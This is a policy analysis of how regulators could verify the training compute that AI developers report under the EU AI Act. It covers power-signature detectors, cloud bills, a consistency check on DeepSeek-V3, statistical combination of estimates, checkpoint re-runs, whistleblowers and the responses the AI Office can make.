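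Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre. In the simulation, one job used 90% of the computing power, and a site with several large jobs could be harder to read. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. A more basic problem is that the detector needs at least two readings a second, which monthly or hourly electricity records don't provide. An inspector who becomes suspicious after a model's release can therefore use it only if someone installed a suitable meter before the run began.

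Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of training, serving and non-AI work. A classifier told the three apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise by its weight updates, which draw less power than the calculations around them.

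Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as serving in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the others, and it caught at least 99% of the samples for three of the four. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between decoy queries. The classifier caught 48–88% of these samples, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's own sensors instead, and detected only about 43% of training in its hardest disguise.

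These detectors can show that a site declared as serving customers was training, or support a developer's claim that it wasn't. They don't measure how much training took place, so the inspector still needs the energy use or chip-hours to estimate the size of the run. A site meter is more practical than a probe on every chip, and would be most useful for dividing the site's electricity between periods of training and serving.

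### Which model were the chips training?

Even if an inspector could identify all the training, much of it would belong to experiments and models that the developer never released. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final training runs of their released models.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
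|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the training runs. Their estimate is particularly uncertain for MiniMax, because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

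These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher. But the table leaves out the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they took only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

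Using a company's total bill to estimate one model's training compute can give a figure that is far too high. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, MiniMax's $141 million bill would pay for 47 to 94 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. By the 6ND rule, training MiniMax-01, one of the models the company released in that period, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who attributed the whole bill to this model would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20 to 40 and wrongly put it far above the EU threshold.

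Scaling the bill down by a typical share wouldn't solve the problem. The three shares alone imply an error factor of about 2, or 3.6 after correcting for the small sample. They also don't show how each company divided its final runs among several models.

A total bill is much more useful for clearing a developer than for accusing one. Heim and colleagues point out that the compute a customer used for everything is an upper limit on what it used for any single model. At 60% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 4.6 million H100-hours on 16-bit numbers and 2.3 million on 8-bit numbers. If a developer used fewer than 2.3 million H100-hours in total, none of its models can be above the threshold unless its utilisation was exceptionally high.

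This conclusion depends on having all the bills from the period when the developer worked on the model. About half of Kimi K2.5's training compute, for example, came from the earlier run that produced Kimi K2. An inspector who looked only at bills from the months before Kimi K2.5's release could miss that half.

To use bills as evidence against a developer, the inspector needs to know what else the chips were doing. The inspector can ask the developer to list its large jobs, with the site, number of chips, and start and end dates of each, and then compare the list with the cloud company's records. A dishonest developer might describe part of the hidden run as experiments, but it would have to explain why thousands of chips worked together on them for weeks.

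### A consistency check on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for an outsider to compare both formulas. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says that pre-training took about 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours.

An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Denain and Wu. At full speed, 2.66 million hours on these chips would give

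(2.66 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The run therefore achieved about 35% of 16-bit peak. This is within Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50%, and at the top of the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. One reason it is so high for this chip may be that DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. If the chip runs twice as fast on those, the run used about 17% of its 8-bit peak. (Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15, which would make it 23%.)

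An outsider can confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the weights, and the peak speed, which is a property of the chip. The token count and the chip-hours come only from DeepSeek.

The check catches mistakes. Using the total parameter count instead of the active one would imply that the chips ran at about 630% of their 16-bit peak. A token count ten times too high would also imply an impossible utilisation. The agreement shows that the published figures are consistent with each other and that a competent team could have trained the model on the reported hardware.

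A utilisation of 35% doesn't show that the reported figures are true. Suppose a developer had trained this model on 59 trillion tokens and used 10.6 million chip-hours. The training compute would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If the developer divided both numbers by four before publishing them, the utilisation would still come out at 35%. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek did this.

Falsifying one of the two figures would be enough. If the developer halved only the token count, the apparent utilisation would fall to about 17% of 16-bit peak. That is low, but Denain and Wu's range for H800s starts at 15%, and the developer could blame slow connections or interruptions.

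The check is much stronger if one of the two figures comes from someone other than the developer. Suppose a cloud company confirmed the 2.66 million hours, and that the developer had used no others. At 60% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the run could hardly have exceeded 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 60% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. A confirmed bill would therefore make it hard to understate pre-training compute by much, even if the inspector had no independent token count. The total would still have to include reinforcement learning and data generation, which those hours don't cover.

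### Developers that own their data centres, and records held abroad

A developer that trains on its own chips doesn't receive a bill. It may have internal records of which team used which chips, but these come from the company under inspection, just like its token count. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use hardware that their parent companies own. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house suppliers as to cloud companies, so that a developer can't avoid them by classifying its use as internal. The supplier would then have to keep records, but they still wouldn't be independent.

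Financial statements can have the same gap. Z.ai's published spending on research compute includes what it paid to other companies, but not the cost of research on hardware it owned. An inspector who treated that figure as an upper limit could miss a run on the company's own machines. For owned hardware, the best outside evidence is the supplier's record of chip sales and the electricity supplier's record of the site's power use, but neither shows what the chips were doing.

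The other obstacle is that many of the records are abroad. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office will often need records from a company in another country. The AI Office can demand information from the developer, including copies of its bills, but a developer willing to falsify a compute figure might also leave out a bill. The cloud company would need to confirm that the set is complete, and a foreign cloud company may refuse or may need its government's permission to share a customer's data.

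The American rule of November 2026 works across borders because data centre operators everywhere want Nvidia's chips, and the United States can attach conditions to their export. It did so in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register made strict customer checks a condition for some chip exports to China. The EU has no comparable control over chip supply, so it would have to rely on agreements with other governments. Heim and colleagues consider such agreements essential in any case, since developers could otherwise move their training to countries with weaker oversight.

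Cloud companies keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires, which may not be long enough if doubts about a model arise a year or more after training. A regulator that wants to use bills as evidence should therefore set a retention period in advance and require the records to include at least the type and number of chips, the dates and the customer's identity.

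## Combine the evidence and decide what to do next

An inspector may have several estimates of the compute used in a training run, based on benchmark scores, the API and a cloud company's bills. Each may be too imprecise to act on alone. Combining them reduces the error, but by less if the estimates go wrong for the same reasons. The inspector then has to choose a response that fits the strength of the evidence, because evidence that justifies a letter to the developer may be much too weak to justify a fine.

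### Weight each estimate by its precision

The usual method is a weighted average of logarithms. Each x below is the log10 of an estimate in FLOP, and its weight w is one divided by its variance (the square of its σ):

x = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = 1/σ²

If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has

σ = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Halving σ quadruples the weight, so one check counts for as much as four others that are half as precise.

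The inspector should combine the estimates and then apply a single alarm line. If the inspector flagged a report whenever any one of three independent checks crossed its own line, they would wrongly flag 14% of honest reports instead of 5%.

Comparing the estimates can also help detect a failed check. Two independent checks with σ of 0.43 and 0.46 should differ by more than a factor of 17 only one time in twenty. A larger gap suggests that one of them has failed, perhaps because the model refuses to answer obscure questions. The inspector should then find out which one failed, since averaging a good estimate with a bad one gives a worse estimate.

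### Checks that share an assumption

The formula for σ assumes that the checks' errors are unrelated, but checks on a finished model often have errors with the same cause. Unusually good training data, for example, can make a model score higher on benchmarks and recall more facts than other models trained with the same compute. The capability check then overestimates its compute, and the API check overestimates its size. Both checks also rely mostly on open models for calibration, so both estimates could be wrong in the same direction if closed developers train differently.

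The correlation ρ measures how much two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always match. If n checks all have the same σ and every pair has the same correlation, their average has

σ(average) = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each check has a σ of 0.43 and the correlation between checks is 0.5, combining two checks lowers σ to 0.37 and combining ten lowers it to 0.32. Even an unlimited number of checks would only lower it to 0.30, an error factor of about 3.2. The 0.5 is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured the correlation between the capability and API checks. An agency could measure it by running both checks on the same set of models with known compute.

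A second check sometimes adds nothing. Suppose an inspector has the weights and assumes 20 trillion training tokens, which gives an error factor of 4. The inspector then adds an API estimate based on the same 20 trillion. The API check can only reveal the model's size, which the inspector already knows from the file, and the token count is still a guess. The API estimate should therefore get zero weight, and the error factor stays at 4. The formula for independent errors would wrongly lower it to about 3.

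### A report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Benchmark scores suggest 4 × 10^25, and the API check suggests 3 × 10^25. The developer's bills show 140 million H100-hours of research use. If the final run used 15% of those hours, it took 21 million H100-hours, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The bill estimate has a σ of 0.24, which allows for the 15% share being off by about a factor of 2 and for uncertain utilisation.

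| Check | Estimate (FLOP) | log10 | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 4 × 10^25 | 25.60 | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| API | 3 × 10^25 | 25.48 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| Bills, with an assumed training share | 3 × 10^25 | 25.48 | 0.24 | 17.4 |

Neither of the first two checks would flag the report on its own. The capability estimate is 5 times the reported figure, just under its threshold of 5.1, and the API estimate is 3.75 times, under its threshold of 5.6.

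**Capabilities and API, if independent.** The weighted average is

(5.4 × 25.60 + 4.7 × 25.48) / 10.1 = 25.54

or 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a σ of 1/√10.1 = 0.31. The threshold is at 25, which is 0.54 lower, or 1.7 standard deviations. With a flat prior, which treats every value on the log scale as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true figure is below 10^25 is about 4%.

**The same two, with a correlation of 0.5.** The combined variance is now

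σ² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = 0.148

so σ is 0.38. The best estimate is still about 3.5 × 10^25, but the threshold is only 1.4 standard deviations away and the chance of being below it is about 8%. The capability estimate alone would also have given 8%, so the API check has told the inspector almost nothing new. The combined estimate is 4.4 times the reported figure and only just crosses the combined alarm line of 4.3.

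The errors in a bill come from utilisation and the training share, so the inspector can reasonably treat them as independent of the errors in the other two estimates. The correlated pair has a weight of 1/0.148 = 6.8, and the bills have a weight of 17.4. The combined estimate is 25.50, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a σ of 0.20. The threshold is 2.4 standard deviations away, and the chance that the true compute is below it is 0.7%.

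That last figure depends heavily on the 15% share, because the bills carry 72% of the weight. The share comes from only three companies. If the inspector corrects for the small sample, σ for the bills rises from 0.24 to 0.37 and the chance of being below the threshold rises to about 3%. If this developer put only 5% of its hours into the final run, the estimate from the bills would be 10^25, and the chance would be 23%.

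The flat prior also makes the case look stronger than it is, because it doesn't account for how rare false reports may be. Suppose one report in twenty is false, and the true compute behind false reports ranges from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on the log scale. The chance that this report is false is then about 10% after the capability and API checks, and about 50% after the bills. The inspector has good reason to demand records but can't yet conclude that the developer lied.

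### When the true figure is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose the developer files the same report, but the run took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the report understates the compute by a factor of 1.9. The next table compares the two cases. For the smaller run, the third column assumes the estimates are exactly right, and the last column allows for their usual errors.

| Evidence | Chance of being below 10^25 in the first case | The same, if the estimate is 1.5 × 10^25 | Chance of flagging the smaller run |
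|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities alone | 8% | 34% | 16% |
| Capabilities and API, independent | 4% | 29% | 22% |
| Capabilities and API, correlation 0.5 | 8% | 32% | 18% |
| All three, with that correlation | 0.7% | 19% | 38% |

Even with all three checks, the inspector would miss this false report more than half the time. Raising the alarm line to allow for the EU's 30% margin would halve the chance of flagging the report, to 19%. If every estimate were exactly right, the inspector would still put the chance that the model was below the threshold at 19%.

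The inspector would need an error factor of about 1.4, or 1.2 with the 30% margin, to catch this understatement nine times in ten. Reaching 1.4 would take about 21 independent checks, each as accurate as the capability estimate. The available checks aren't independent, so adding more of them won't reduce the error that far, and the inspector needs records of the run itself.

### An order of work

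An agency can't demand complete records for every model, so it should start with the checks that need the fewest resources. These are benchmark scores, API queries and public information about a developer's hardware, which it can use on every report, including those well below the threshold. This round should wrongly flag few enough honest developers that the agency can question them all.

The agency should next ask flagged developers for their calculations by both formulas, the breakdown by stage, and the operations they excluded. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. Honest results would almost never differ that much by chance, although an arithmetic mistake could produce such a gap.

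The factor-of-10 test is too lenient to use alone. If a developer falsified one figure and left the other accurate, the test would reliably catch it only if the false figure was at least about 17 times too low. Asking for an explanation at a factor of 2 would reduce that to about 3.4 times, but would also mean questioning roughly one honest developer in ten. A tenfold threshold is also of little use for comparing the inspector's own estimates with the reported figure, since the highest estimate in the case above is only five times that figure.

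If the documents don't explain the gap, the agency should seek the cloud company's records of the same run. Article 91 covers requests only to the model's developer, but Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. An honest developer under suspicion would have good reason to do so.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter use of such records, called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre lists everything its chips did, inspectors verify the list, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the paper's example, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 2 × 10^24 below the threshold. Closing that gap would take 1.4 million H100-hours, so the developer would have to account for 99% of its 140 million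 hours. Few developers could document their experiments and failed jobs that completely, but an inspector can still make progress by concentrating on jobs that used thousands of chips for weeks.

**Checkpoints and partial re-runs.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that a developer saves during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep these copies, along with the settings and the exact order of the training data. An inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the second. The two won't be identical, because small hardware differences change the result even when the records are accurate.

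Repeating 1% of a declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 56,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $80,000 to $170,000 to rent. That is affordable for a handful of suspicious cases. If a share f of the intervals between checkpoints is false, re-running n of them at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

Re-running ten intervals would find a false one 89% of the time if a fifth of all intervals were false, but only 40% of the time if a twentieth were. The inspector could improve these odds by starting with the intervals in which the weights changed most.

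The first checkpoint needs its own test because a developer could present the later part of a long training run as the whole run. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate their starting weights with a known random-number method, so an inspector can confirm that no training came before them.

Re-running training would give much better evidence than any check on the finished model, but it can't yet serve as proof. Researchers have found ways to fake training histories that pass the original version of the test, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. Developers would also need to keep checkpoints that can each take up terabytes, and would want the re-runs done on isolated machines that both sides trust. Even a perfect re-run of the weight updates would not count the compute used to generate data.

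**Whistleblowers.** An employee can report a false compute figure at any point in this process. Erben and colleagues propose protecting staff at cloud companies as well as at AI developers, and note that the AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

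A specific tip can be more useful than another statistical check. If an employee names the cluster or reveals the number of training tokens, the inspector knows which record to request. A confirmed token count would also remove most of the error in a weights-based estimate. But no agency can count on getting a tip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but that how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

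### Which response the evidence justifies

The AI Office can respond in several ways, which require different kinds of evidence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's formal powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for information. The next table gives a reasonable standard of evidence for each response. Apart from the legal conditions, these standards are judgements about how to use the checks.

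| Response | Suitable evidence | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | A combined estimate above the alarm line, or a credible tip | After the capability and API checks |
| Formal request under Article 91 | A gap that the AI Office needs records to explain | After the same checks, and certainly after the bills |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | Answers that are insufficient to assess compliance | If the documents leave the gap unexplained |
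| Designation | Capabilities or impact comparable to those of the most advanced models | If the model performs at that level, whatever its compute |
| Fine | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | Only after reliable records contradict the developer |

The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, which is useful when the gap between reported and estimated compute may come from a misunderstanding about what to count. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can formally request the developer's required documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article doesn't require the Commission to show that a violation is probable, so modest statistical evidence of a discrepancy should be enough to explain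 why it is asking.

A formal request also makes a later case easier to prove. A developer can defend an inaccurate FLOP total as a good-faith estimate, but a false statement about which cluster it used or how many tokens it processed is harder to defend that way. If the developer said that its run took 5.6 million H100-hours and the cloud company's records for that run showed 21 million, the Commission could rely on the contradiction instead of a probability estimate.

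Before the European Commission evaluates the model, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts, but its implementing regulation requires it to consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation's list of what access can include doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints. The Commission could probably request those as additional information under Article 91, if the developer has kept them.

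The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission about it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for this designation.

The criteria match the available evidence well. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes parameter count, dataset size, benchmark results and training compute, and it allows the Commission to infer compute from estimated cost, training time or energy use. An inspector's estimates can therefore support a designation without proving that the developer lied. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

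To fine a developer under Article 101, the European Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A compute estimate from the finished model is not evidence of either. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists refusing a request for information or access to a model as grounds for a fine, so the Commission can fine a developer for refusing without first establishing the true compute.

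Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the evidence, so they could challenge an assumed training share or a σ based on seven models. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a violation and a serious risk to the public interest. A suspicious compute estimate alone would seldom meet that standard.

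### How precise do the checks need to be?

People who work on compute rules disagree about whether errors of this size matter, in large part because they want to use the compute figure for different purposes.

Heim and Koessler see a compute threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Tests of those models' capabilities then help determine what safety measures they need. Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, where a threshold of 45 million monthly users determines which platforms must assess their risks. They consider the exact details of measurement "not critical" because the compute of large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months of growth, and a fivefold error about 14 months.

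This is a good argument for tolerating differences between honest measurement methods, but it is weaker for false reports, because a developer that lies always chooses the lower figure. A filter's mistakes can also be hard to correct later, because a developer that reports a figure just below the threshold avoids the evaluations that might have shown its model to be dangerous. Growth doesn't necessarily solve this, since a small developer could keep releasing models near the threshold for years.

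Defenders of a coarse filter can answer that these missed models are usually far from the most advanced. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify roughly the top 10 to 20 models. The largest known run used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to produce one of them. Missing such models may therefore reduce safety only slightly, but honest competitors with similar models would still bear costs that the dishonest developer avoided.

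Erben and colleagues argue that compute errors matter less because the Commission can designate a model by its capabilities. They are responding to Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds who points out that smaller models often outperform larger ones. If a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP performs like one of the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it whether the report is false or the developer was efficient. Reasoning training and distillation make benchmark scores a poor measure of compute, but the scores can still support designation because the extra capability is real.

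A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from varied benchmarks into a few capability measures, then using them to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also consider a model's number of users and its access to tools.

Designation by capability comes late and requires a decision. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but the compute threshold can trigger a notification before training starts. To designate a model, officials have to choose it, assemble the evidence and defend their choice, and the developer may have made the model perform badly on tests. Designation also won't help much with the run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the model would have to match the capability of the most advanced models. Designation is a good backstop for strong models with doubtful compute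 figures, but it doesn't make the figures enforceable.

Researchers who design verification for international treaties have the strictest requirements. A total FLOP count can't show what data a developer used or whether it tested the model, so it is too weak to verify rules about those things. Baker and colleagues also assume that a government may be helping to hide violations. They want inspectors to verify the declared uses of AI chips and to confirm that there are no undeclared ones, and they propose several largely independent sources of evidence:

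- **Chips.** Security features built into the chips record traces of what they did.
- **Networks.** Devices attached to the cables intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much computing took place, while trusted machines re-run parts of the declared work.
- **People.** Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies provide evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware.

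Such evidence could address the main weakness of bills and power records, which is that they don't identify the model. In Shavit's version, each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times. Inspectors later examine a sample of chips, and the developer must produce a training history that matches each fingerprint. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its completion. That assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

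Most of this technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect the chip, network and sensor methods to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether hardware verification between states is possible. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it couldn't be done. The board also notes that add-on power and bandwidth meters can't show what the chips were computing.

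Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology if governments agree to allow them. Such an agreement would take far more political will than asking a developer for documents. A domestic regulator has less need for such a system because it can compel answers from companies that want to sell in its market. The hardware methods also can't reconstruct a training run that finished before anyone installed them.

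Even Shavit's design is guaranteed to detect only runs at least twice the size of the chosen limit, though Shavit suggests that missing a smaller violation may have limited consequences. With the limit set at 10^25 FLOP, the system wouldn't be guaranteed to catch the run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP either. Inspectors could solve this by setting the limit at half the legal threshold, but they would then have to examine roughly twice as many chips.
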